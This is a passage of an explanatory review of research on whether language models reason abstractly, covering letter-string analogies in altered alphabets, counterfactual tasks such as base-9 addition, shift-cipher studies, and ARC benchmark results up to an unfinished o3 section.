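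A later experiment separated perception from abstraction more directly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models describe each picture without seeing the others, then solve the puzzle with the descriptions available. The same models did significantly better this way on three sets of ARC-style puzzles. After reading the models' written reasoning, the researchers attributed about 80% of failures to misperceived pictures. That share may be too high, because they blamed each failure on the earliest mistake, and a model that misread a grid might have missed the rule anyway. Still, since the descriptions improved performance, it is risky to treat a low score on pictures as a measure of abstraction.

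GPT-4's measured failure on the text puzzles no longer reflects what language models can do. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues found that the reasoning model o3 got 77% of ConceptARC grids right from text on a single guess, compared with 73% for people.

### The debate over understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer released their survey of the wider debate in October 2022, before GPT-4 came out, and published it in a journal in 2023. They describe two camps. One held that large language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet as well as people. Its members pointed to the models' fluent conversation and to tests of language understanding, on which Google's PaLM often equalled or beat people. Models had kept improving as developers made them larger, and some researchers adopted the slogan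 "Scale is all you need."

The other camp replied that training on text teaches a model the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle. These critics attributed the impression that models understand language to the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that people believed understood them.

In Mitchell and Krakauer's view, people understand the world through concepts. These are mental models of things, situations, events and oneself, and they include knowledge of what causes what. Mitchell and Krakauer use astronomy to show how such understanding develops. Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion by gravity. Each step made the account more compact, and Newton's also supplied a cause. A compact causal model lets people make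 predictions from little data, explain them to others, and intervene to check whether they are right. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the language models of the time relied on an enormous number of statistical correlations instead.

They left three questions open:

- Is it a mistake even to speak of understanding in a system that connects words only with other words?
- Do language models form something like human concepts without any physical experience, and do larger models form better ones?
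- If they don't, could correlations on such a scale still do everything that human understanding does?

They suggested that if the answer to the last question is yes, it may make more sense to speak of a different mode of understanding than of shortcuts. They compared this with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes with what some call an "alien" intuition. They expected statistical models to do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are clear.

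### What a test could refute

That last expectation is the easiest part to test because it is a forecast, although it has no date. A machine that beat people at problems with little data and clear causes would be evidence against it. The grid puzzles partly fit that description, since each offers only a few examples of a compact rule. If they count as such problems, o3's score is evidence against the forecast, but weaker evidence if o3 often used rules that the puzzle designers did not intend.

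They said that the AI systems of 2022 had only "limited sparks" of the abilities that concepts give people. A test could also refute this statement, one ability at a time. ConceptARC gives it some support for GPT-4 on simple spatial ideas, though the doubts about text still apply.

Whether models form concepts is a factual question, but no test score can answer it because, as Mitchell and Krakauer warned, tests may contain hidden regularities that models could exploit. Researchers would need to find something inside the network that works like a concept, then show that altering it changes the model's answers across many different uses of that concept.

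No experiment could show that talk of machine understanding is a category mistake, because that depends on what "understanding" means. Mitchell and Krakauer concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. Without one, a skeptic can accept any test score and still deny that the model understands. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still sets out their concept-based account and describes the debate as ongoing.

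## 2022 to 2024: letter-string analogies in altered alphabets

GPT-3 could not solve any of the letter-string puzzles Mitchell tried in 2020 unless she included a solved example. Two years later, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), reported that a newer version of GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy, with no solved examples in the prompt. Critics suspected that the model had seen similar puzzles in training. When they rewrote the puzzles in made-up alphabets, its scores fell, and the two sides argued over why.

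### GPT-3 against students

OpenAI had trained the newer version, text-davinci-003, to respond to people's requests. That may be why it no longer needed a solved example, though Webb and colleagues found that some earlier versions also did well on part of the test.

They used four kinds of problem: word analogies, stories, letter strings and grids of numbers. Between 40 and 57 students attempted each kind. The letter strings involved six kinds of change, shown here with shortened examples:

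| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | f g h → f g h i |
| Move the last letter forward | f g h → f g i |
| Move the first letter back | g h i → f h i |
| Remove a repeated letter | f g g h → f g h |
| Fix a letter that is out of place | f g w i → f g h i |
| Sort the letters | h g f i → f g h i |

In the simplest puzzles, the solver applies the same change to another short string of letters. In harder ones, the second string might run backwards, contain doubled letters, skip letters or use numbers instead. Some puzzles combine up to three of these.

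GPT-3's odds of giving the intended answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) were 1.76 times the students' odds. Most of its advantage came from the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 and the students both did worse on puzzles with more complications, and they tended to struggle with the same puzzles.

The number grids, called digit matrices, imitate Raven's intelligence test in text. Here is an easy one, whose answer is 8:

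```
[4] [5] [6]
[5] [6] [7]
[6] [7] [ ]
```

GPT-3 beat the average student on every type of digit matrix, although the best student solved all of them. People still did better than GPT-3 on the stories.

The letter-string result may not extend to other models. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download, and published the results under the same main title. They confirmed the findings on digit matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

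### A shuffled alphabet

Letter-string puzzles have circulated since the 1980s, and a number of websites discuss them, so GPT-3 might have learned their usual patterns. One way to check is to pose the same puzzles in an altered alphabet.

Suppose the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" becomes "m q t", what does "q a t" become? The rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it in this alphabet, as t follows a. Since z follows t, the answer is "q a z".

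A wrong answer can also show how the solver went wrong. A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet would say "q a u", because u normally follows t. A solver who took the change literally, as "replace the last letter with t", would leave "q a t" as it is.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried this on GPT-3. They shuffled all 26 letters and printed the new order at the top of each prompt. They also widened the steps from one letter to two, so that in the ordinary alphabet "f g h" would become "f g j". They gave the model 50 simple puzzles of each type. In a May 2024 revision, they compared GPT-3 with 121 students at the University of Washington.

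With both alterations, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types. It did about as well as before on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the solver only deletes or rearranges letters already in the puzzle and never has to pick a new one from the shuffled alphabet. The students did well throughout, although Webb had expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people too.

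A weakness of the experiment is that it changed both the order of the alphabet and the step size at once. GPT-3 was also tested on the shuffled alphabet with ordinary one-letter steps, to check that it could handle a new alphabet at all, but the students were not. Hodel and West counted GPT-3 as passing this check because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type but one. That threshold is lenient, since a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy and still pass.

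Hodel and West also doubted that outscoring people on these puzzles proves much. They pointed out that adults would outscore children, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. They added that if GPT-3 made more errors on the puzzles that people found hard, that might only mean that the web has fewer solutions to hard puzzles.

### People and three GPT models

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, altered the alphabet more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and leaving the rest in place. For each number of moved letters, they made seven alphabets, with 60 simple puzzles per alphabet. They also made two alphabets of non-letter symbols and wrote 40 puzzles in those. No puzzle required a step of more than one place along the alphabet.

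They recruited 136 people online, excluded two who failed attention checks, and gave the same kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75% of the puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet. The models did worse when letters were out of their usual order, and worse still with symbols.

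Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models had understood the new alphabets by asking them which letter came just before or just after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter almost perfectly. It named the previous letter at least 93% of the time, even when one of the two letters had moved. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. In alphabets with two letters moved, it made no mistakes on pairs of letters that had stayed in place, but it named the previous letter only 49% of the time when the pair included a moved letter. GPT-4 could therefore usually identify neighboring letters in the new alphabets, yet it still missed more than half of the puzzles.

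Strict marking does not seem to be the main reason GPT-4 scored lower than people. Letter-string puzzles have no official answers, and Lewis and Mitchell marked responses against the answers that Webb's group had judged best. In samples of the mistakes, 39% of people's and 22% of GPT-4's followed some other valid rule, such as the literal one. Crediting those answers would raise people from 75% to roughly 85% and GPT-4 from 45% to roughly 57%, though this estimate is crude because the samples were not fully random.

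The models also had to answer immediately. The prompt ended with an open bracket for the model to fill in, and Lewis and Mitchell cut off the reply at the closing bracket. People could look back and forth between the puzzle and the alphabet for as long as they liked.

### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They accepted that GPT-4 did badly on puzzles in a shuffled alphabet but disputed the reason. They argued that these puzzles require the solver to convert letters into positions in a list, and that language models are bad at counting, so a model might be able to make the analogy and still get the answer wrong.

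To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write short programs and run them. They gave it Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet and the puzzles, without suggesting that it use code. In one puzzle, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up each letter's position, counting from zero:

```
q  a  h  v    →  q  a  h  m
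12 13 14 15   →  12 13 14 17

k  w  b  f    →  k  w  b  ?
3  4  5  6    →  3  4  5  8
```

It noted that the last position had gone up by two, wrote a second program to apply the same change to "k w b f", and found that position 8 was t.

In the version of their reply published in *PNAS Nexus*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% of such puzzles without code. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people they recruited online. When they told the code-running version not to use code, it solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code itself. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step in words helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people.

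Hodel and West had put their puzzles online before this version of GPT-4 finished training, so its training data might have included them. To check, Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new shuffled alphabet. The scores were nearly the same, so memorization of the original puzzles is unlikely to explain them.

The preprint lists GPT-4's errors by type. From these we can work out how many puzzles it solved with code, out of ten in each cell:

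| Change | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

That makes 70 out of 120, or 58%. The single success in the top right cell supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 had measured the step in that puzzle, but in the other nine of that type it did not use code to measure the step and wrongly assumed that it was one letter.

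GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that involved fixing a letter, though 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. Sorting puzzles are ambiguous in the same way. In the small alphabet above, "m t a q z" can become "m q a t z" either by sorting the letters or by swapping the second and fourth. Given "z q a t m", sorting produces "m q a t z" and swapping produces "z t a q m". Webb and colleagues marked only the sorted answer as correct.

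### Does the code replace part of the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver given "q a t" needs to know only that z follows t in the altered alphabet, not that t is the fourth letter. They added that Hofstadter had designed letter-string puzzles to exclude arithmetic, so a solver who subtracts one position from another is not solving the puzzle as intended.

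The code solved only part of the problem. After turning the letters into numbers, GPT-4 still had to identify what changed between the first two strings and apply that change to the third. It also numbered the letters without being told to. Webb and colleagues compare this to people restating an unfamiliar problem in familiar terms, which is a large part of how analogy helps people solve problems. A model that could only repeat puzzles from its training data would probably not have done this.

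But numbering the letters also removed what made the puzzle unfamiliar. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet to see whether a model could work with "next" in an order it had never learned. GPT-4 was now working with whole numbers, whose order it knew well. Its success is good evidence that GPT-4 with code can solve these analogies, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 without code failed only because it could not count.

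Webb and colleagues are probably right that counting explains the failures on Hodel and West's two-letter steps, which require the solver to measure a distance. Counting explains the failures on one-letter steps less well, because the solver only needs to find a neighbouring letter, and GPT-4 could do that almost perfectly when Lewis and Mitchell tested it.

Webb and colleagues answered this too, by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, up to two places in either direction. It was right only 10.8% of the time. It could say what came after a given letter but not reliably how two given letters were related. A solver needs both skills to see that t follows a and then find what follows t. If GPT-4 could not see the relation, "counting" may be the wrong name for the problem, because every analogy starts with seeing how two things are related. But the question asked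 for a distance, and GPT-4 might have done better if asked only whether t comes right after a.

In their samples, Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, the equivalent of answering "q a u". Very few people made this mistake. The models' answers suggest that they had reverted to the order learned in training rather than miscounted, since a miscount should produce the wrong letter of the new alphabet.

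A cleaner test would print each letter's position beside it in the prompt and forbid code. If counting were the only obstacle, GPT-4 should then do about as well as people. If it still failed, the difficulty would have to be in finding or applying the rule.

Webb and colleagues agreed that test scores alone would not establish how models make analogies, and that researchers would have to look inside the network. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025), which Webb co-wrote, describes three stages. Parts of the network's early layers turn words into abstract variables based on how the words are related. Parts of the middle layers continue the pattern in those variables, and parts of the later layers turn the result back into a specific word. This is more direct evidence of abstraction than a puzzle score, though it does not explain why GPT-4 failed in shuffled alphabets.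 *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether high scores on analogies come from reasoning about relations or from learned patterns.

### Harder strings, digit matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell's longer study also tested three other kinds of problem from the original UCLA experiments. The first was the harder letter strings. In total, 263 people took the letter-string tests. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

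| Complications in the second string | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49 | 35 | 45 |
| One | 36 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| Two | 32 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| Three | 26 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

A single complication cut people's score by more than half. GPT-3's 33% in that row is slightly inflated because it leaves out the symbol alphabet, which Lewis and Mitchell could not test before OpenAI withdrew the model. With three complications, people and models did poorly in every alphabet. So the finding that people cope easily with an unfamiliar alphabet applies mainly to the simplest puzzles.

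Webb and colleagues had complained that their critics ignored the digit matrices, a type of problem that Webb's team had invented for the study and that could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Lewis and Mitchell then tested 301 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them. In the original format, both models scored 81% and people scored 72%, so the skeptics confirmed that models could beat people on that format.

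They then replaced the digits with symbols, which made almost no difference to the scores of people or models. That is hard to explain if the models had only memorised patterns of numbers. But when they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, both models' scores fell to 48%, while people scored 77%.

When the blank is in the corner, a model can treat the grid as a sequence and write whatever comes next, as it was trained to do. It has to work out the missing entry from what comes before and after when the blank is elsewhere. The rules are the same, so moving the blank should barely affect a solver who understands them. Trouble with counting does not obviously explain the drop, since a puzzle with the same digit all along each row needs no counting. GPT-4 also had no trouble finding the blank in a check on one simple grid, where it identified all nine positions correctly.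 GPT-3.5 identified only six.

The story problems ask which of two stories is the better analogy for a source story. In one problem's source story, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to get them to find out, but cannot reach them and is disappointed. In the correct answer, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but cannot afford them. In the wrong answer, the same girl wants the same records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. Only the correct answer has the same chain of causes as the mule's story.

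GPT-4 judged 18 such problems twice, with the order of the two choices swapped the second time. It was right on all 18 when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that many of the correct stories matched the original almost sentence by sentence, so they rewrote those stories to remove this clue. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%.

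The effect of order is a real flaw, and the same bias appears in the UCLA group's own data. However, GPT-4 did at least as well as people overall, even on the rewritten stories. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledged that 18 problems were too few to show whether rewriting hurt GPT-4 more than it hurt people. The stories support their claim that GPT-4 was less consistent than people, but are poor evidence that it was worse at analogies.

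When Lewis and Mitchell (2025) published the study in a journal, they replaced "Large Language Models" in the title with "GPT Models". The narrower title is more accurate, since they tested models from only one company. They also left out reasoning models, although OpenAI had released o1 two months before their preprint.

### Children, adults and four newer models

Mitchell also worked with a group at the University of Amsterdam to test the puzzles on children. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. None of these is a reasoning model. The study appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026, by which time all four were well behind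 the best models.

Everyone solved five short puzzles in the ordinary Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet and in a list of keyboard symbols such as * and @. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code. Each model took the test about 55 times, with slightly different letters. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
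|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

In the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o did about as well as adults and far better than children. With unfamiliar symbols, the children did better than every model. The children were not especially good at the puzzles, but they did no worse with symbols than with letters.

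Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models for the letters one or two places before or after a given one, which helps test the counting explanation. Llama did well in Latin and Greek but badly with symbols, just as it had on the analogies, so its trouble with the analogies may have come from difficulty finding letters in the list. Claude did well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%, so difficulty finding letters cannot be the main reason for its drop.

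When the researchers tested each rule separately, the models had no trouble repeating a symbol, which doesn't require knowing the alphabet's order, but had more trouble moving backwards or skipping ahead. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models could not form a working representation of a new alphabet on the spot, even when given the whole alphabet. They agreed with earlier researchers that robust transfer by analogy is uniquely human.

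That last claim is much broader than the evidence from five puzzles and four models. Some of GPT-4o's supposed errors were also defensible, because 13% of its answers followed the literal rule, which neither children nor adults used. If those answers counted as correct, GPT-4o would score about 78% across the three alphabets, compared with the children's 66%.

The researchers also limited each reply to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for an answer but not for any working, such as going through the list one symbol at a time. The experiment therefore measured how well the models could solve the puzzles without writing out steps. Later researchers gave similar puzzles to reasoning models.

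## 2023 to 2024: familiar tasks with changed rules

In July 2023 Wu and colleagues tested models on eleven familiar tasks, from addition to chess, with one rule changed in each, much as shuffling the alphabet changes only one rule of a familiar puzzle. Two months later, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common and rare versions of tasks such as decoding messages and sorting words. In both studies, GPT-4 did much better on the common versions. The two groups explained this differently, and their explanations lead to different expectations for a stronger model.

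### Adding in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9 the same digits add up to 100:

```
  27      7 + 2 = nine: write 0, carry 1
+ 62      2 + 6 + 1 = nine: write 0, carry 1
----
 100
```

We can check this by converting to base 10. In base 9, 27 is two nines plus seven, or 25, and 62 is six nines plus two, or 56. Their sum is 81, or nine nines, which is written as 100 in base 9.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases and told it to think step by step. It got 98% right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. They left out every base-9 sum whose answer would look the same in base 10, so a model that always added in base 10 would have scored zero on the base-9 sums. GPT-4 could therefore add in base 9 some of the time.

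A low score might also mean that GPT-4 had not understood the instruction. To rule this out, the researchers added a comprehension check to each task, an easier question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9. Half of the 200 questions involved a carry like this. GPT-4 got 90% right in base 9, so even if all its mistakes were on carries, it got 80% of the carry questions right, but it still got most of the base-9 sums wrong.

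### The other tasks

The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores on ten of the eleven tasks when prompted to think step by step. The last column shows its scores on the comprehension check under the changed rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98 | 39 | 90 |
| Say what a program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74 | 25 | 91 |
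| Find a sentence's subject and verb | Verb first, then object, then subject | 76 | 70 | 99 |
| Draw conclusions from premises | Premises defy common sense | 99 | 83 | 97 |
| Give objects' positions in a room | North and south swap | 98 | 71 | 100 |
| Draw an object by writing code | Upside down | 86 | 51 | 99 |
| Finger a guitar chord | Lowest string tuned to D | 43 | 26 | 100 |
| Name a note in a famous tune | A key other than C major | 64 | 45 | 94 |
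| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap squares | 88 | 54 | 100 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Exactly two cards share a number | 100 | 61 | 96 |

The eleventh task was writing programs in the altered programming language. On problems where the change mattered, GPT-4's score fell from 83% to 41%.

Some of these drops are better evidence than others. In the logic task, the researchers chose 81 problems in which GPT-4 already rated every premise as true and its rating of the conclusion matched the right answer. It could have solved the original versions without using the premises. The changed versions removed that help, so the fall from 99% to 83% reflects its loss as well as any weakness in logic.

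The chess result is more damaging. Half of the 400 openings were legal only on the ordinary board and half only on the altered one, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4's 54% is too close to that to show any skill. GPT-4 was not simply applying the ordinary rules, because it would then have been wrong on nearly every opening. It could say where the knights and bishops now stood, but it could not reliably work out which moves were legal as a result.

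The scores depended partly on how common the altered rule was. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4 scored 60% and 74% in those, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Closeness to base 10 cannot explain this pattern, because bases 9 and 11 are closer to it than bases 8 and 16 are.

When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, and its score in base 8 rose to 99.9%, matching base 10. Wu and colleagues noted that the gains were levelling off. But a model that improves this much after reading sixteen examples is not far from having the general method.

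### What Wu and colleagues concluded

*Reasoning or Reciting?* says the choice in its title is "not a dichotomy". The models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks. In the altered SET task, for example, GPT-4 saw twelve cards, was told two members of the set and had to pick the third from the remaining ten. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Models that were better at the usual version of a task also tended to be better at the altered one, as we would expect if some of the skill carried over.

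Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some abstract ability to solve the tasks, but often also relied on "narrow, non-transferable procedures". They kept this conclusion when they published the study at a conference in 2024. People often repeat a stronger claim, that the models were only reciting.

The results on longer sums were ambiguous. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues took the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, since extra digits make little difference if the answer comes from memory. But there are tens of millions of pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 can hardly have memorised most of their sums. Ordinary slips could also produce the base-9 figures, since a solver who gets each column right 62% of the time will get about 39% of two-digit sums and 15%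 of four-digit sums right. GPT-4's steeper fall in base 16, from 74% to 9%, needs some other explanation.

### Why the probability of an answer might matter

McCoy and colleagues at Princeton University started from the fact that developers train language models to predict each word from the words before it, which is called autoregression. They argued that a system shaped by one problem will show traces of that problem when people use it for another. They compared this to the human back, which aches partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs.

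From this they derived three predictions about a model's accuracy:

- It will be higher on tasks that appear often in web text than on equally complex tasks that appear rarely.
- It will be higher when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
- It will sometimes be higher when the question is a probable piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

The second prediction is the surprising one, because many tasks have exactly one right answer, however odd that answer looks. The argument uses Bayes' rule, a standard formula of probability:

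P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. It is proportional to how well the answer fits the question, multiplied by how probable the answer is as a piece of text on its own. If a model knew a code perfectly, only the right answer would fit, and the last term would make no difference. When its knowledge is imperfect, several answers fit to some degree, and the last term can determine which is most probable.

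One of the coded sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" If the coded letters fit "owl" ten times better than "own", but "own" is a thousand times more probable at the end of that sentence, the product is a hundred times larger for "own". GPT-4 answered "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it calculated these terms, not that the network actually does so.

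### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" To decode it, the solver moves each letter back. The method is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some shifts far more than others.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site and encoded them with every shift. The prompt named the shift and included one solved example. These are the percentages of sentences that the models decoded perfectly:

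| Shift | Where it appears | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explanations of how ciphers work | 0 | 82 |
| 2 | Rare | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Julius Caesar's cipher | 0 | 76 |
| 13 | Online forums, to hide spoilers | 21 | 51 |
| The other 21 | Rare | 0 | Under 3 |

A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could almost certainly decode a shift of 2. The order of GPT-4's three successes doesn't fully match the theory. A shift of 13 was the most common in the web text that the researchers sampled, but GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. They suggest that its training data had a different mix of documents.

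Next they kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences. They replaced words in the ordinary sentences to make odd but grammatical ones, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then scrambled the word order to make nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones. When it encoded sentences instead, so that the unencoded text was the input, it scored 21% on ordinary sentences and 11% on scrambled ones. That fits the third prediction, although on three other tasks the probability of the input made no clear difference to GPT-4's performance.

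GPT-4's wrong answers also support the theory. When it could not decode a message, it often produced a famous line. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, encoded with a shift of 10, it replied with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could join the first letters of seven words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. Sorting backwards is not hard in itself, because GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending order 82% of the time and descending order 80% of the time. Web text mentions those two orders about equally often.

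McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them, and most of their prompts asked for an answer without any working. They also described Wu's result as a special case of their own. No shift is "normal" in the way that base 10 is, but GPT-4's accuracy still depended on how common the shift was.

### What each explanation predicts for a stronger model

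According to Wu and colleagues, the models had learned procedures tied to the usual conditions. GPT-4, for example, might have a good procedure for adding in base 10 and a poor one for base 9. McCoy and colleagues argued that probability affects every answer, even on a task the model knows well.

Both explanations predict trouble with a rare task, so a low score on a shift of 2 doesn't distinguish between them. A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes the answer. A stored procedure that moves each letter back 13 places should work as well on "owl" as on "own", so the drop from 51% to 13% favours the second explanation. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had partly memorised the coded forms of particular words, much as it memorises birthdays, which it gave correctly for 99% of the most-mentioned public figures and 23% of the least-mentioned.

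A procedure built for base 10 can explain the drop of 60 percentage points in base 9, but a preference for probable answers cannot. Base-9 sums look like any other numbers, and the base-9 answer 100 is a more common number than the base-10 answer 89.

If stored procedures are the problem, a model that only stores more of them would improve in the more common bases and still fail in the rare ones. A model that learned addition as a general method should do about equally well in every base, including those it has hardly seen.

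McCoy and colleagues expected scores to rise while the pattern remained. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every task but was still sensitive to probability. When they had it decode messages step by step, it did better overall but still favoured shifts of 1, 3 and 13. A perfect score on both the common and rare versions of a task would not refute them, because their claim is about which mistakes a model makes when it makes any. A better test would be a task hard enough that the model still fails sometimes. Failing equally often on both versions would count against their explanation. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reported that, in a first test of this kind on a reasoning model, o1 improved substantially but kept the same pattern.

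One of Wu's results fits neither explanation well. When the researchers rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4's score for placing objects in a room fell from 98% to 9%, below the 17% expected from guessing. Google's PaLM-2, a weaker model on most of the tasks, went from 84% to 91%. PaLM-2's training data may have included more software that draws its axes the other way up. Wu and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that larger models sometimes stick more closely to what they learned in training, which could give a stronger model a bigger gap.

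### Do people do worse too?

Most adults have never added in base 9 and would presumably make more mistakes there than in base 10. An adult who understands carrying has the general method but may still make mistakes when the base changes, so a gap in accuracy between the two bases does not by itself show that a solver lacks the method.

Neither group tested people on its tasks, so Wu and colleagues guessed that people would succeed given enough time. McCoy and colleagues drew on older experiments, in which people did better on a practised task than on a similar new one, and bilingual people did better at mathematics in the language they had practised it in. People also tend to read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it made sense, so McCoy and colleagues thought that people decoding the bridge sentence might well write "own" too. They suspected that most of the effects they had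 found in GPT-4 were weaker in people, but said that proving this would require testing both on the same items.

People show a similar weakness in logic. They tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, a well-established effect that psychologists call belief bias. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models averaged 72% on logic problems that agreed with their stored knowledge and 58% on problems that contradicted it, and compared this gap to belief bias. GPT-4's drop on Wu's logic task is therefore weak evidence of a failing specific to machines.

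The letter-string studies offer the closest direct comparison. People did about as well in altered alphabets as in the ordinary one, at least on the simplest puzzles, but GPT-4 did worse in the altered ones. This supports the skeptics' assumption about people for one easy task. People might find base 9 harder, because they would have to set aside sums they have known by heart since childhood.

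## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models on the three ARC benchmarks

Base-9 sums and shuffled alphabets are altered versions of familiar tasks, but every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a model has no familiar version to rely on. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, GPT-4 close to 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. By December 2026, AI systems had passed 85% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and on two harder versions.

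### Before o3

In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a competition with a grand prize for a program that solves 85% of a hidden set of puzzles. Programs had two guesses per puzzle instead of three. They also had to run offline on limited hardware. This ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4o, so the organisers set up a separate leaderboard for those.

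That same month Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got GPT-4o to solve about half of a set of public ARC puzzles. He had the model write around 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle instead of answering directly. He then ran every program on the puzzle's solved examples and used the ones that reproduced them to answer the test. This can work even if the model is nearly always wrong. If one program in 1,000 has the right rule, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 8,000 has it is more than 99.9%. However, a program can fit the examples and still have the wrong rule.

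Competitors with far less computing power also improved. The best score in the offline competition rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, as ARC Prize (2024) announced that December. Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) describes the winners' methods. Some trained a language model on many extra ARC-style puzzles. Some used test-time training, which adjusts the model again for each test puzzle using variations on that puzzle's examples. Others generated many candidate answers and chose among them by voting or other means. The entries had different strengths, and a large group of them combined could solve 81% of the hidden puzzles.

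The results surprised Mitchell and disappointed her a little, because the winning methods relied on extra practice, extra examples and a lot of computing, and she had liked ARC for requiring none of these.

### o3-preview

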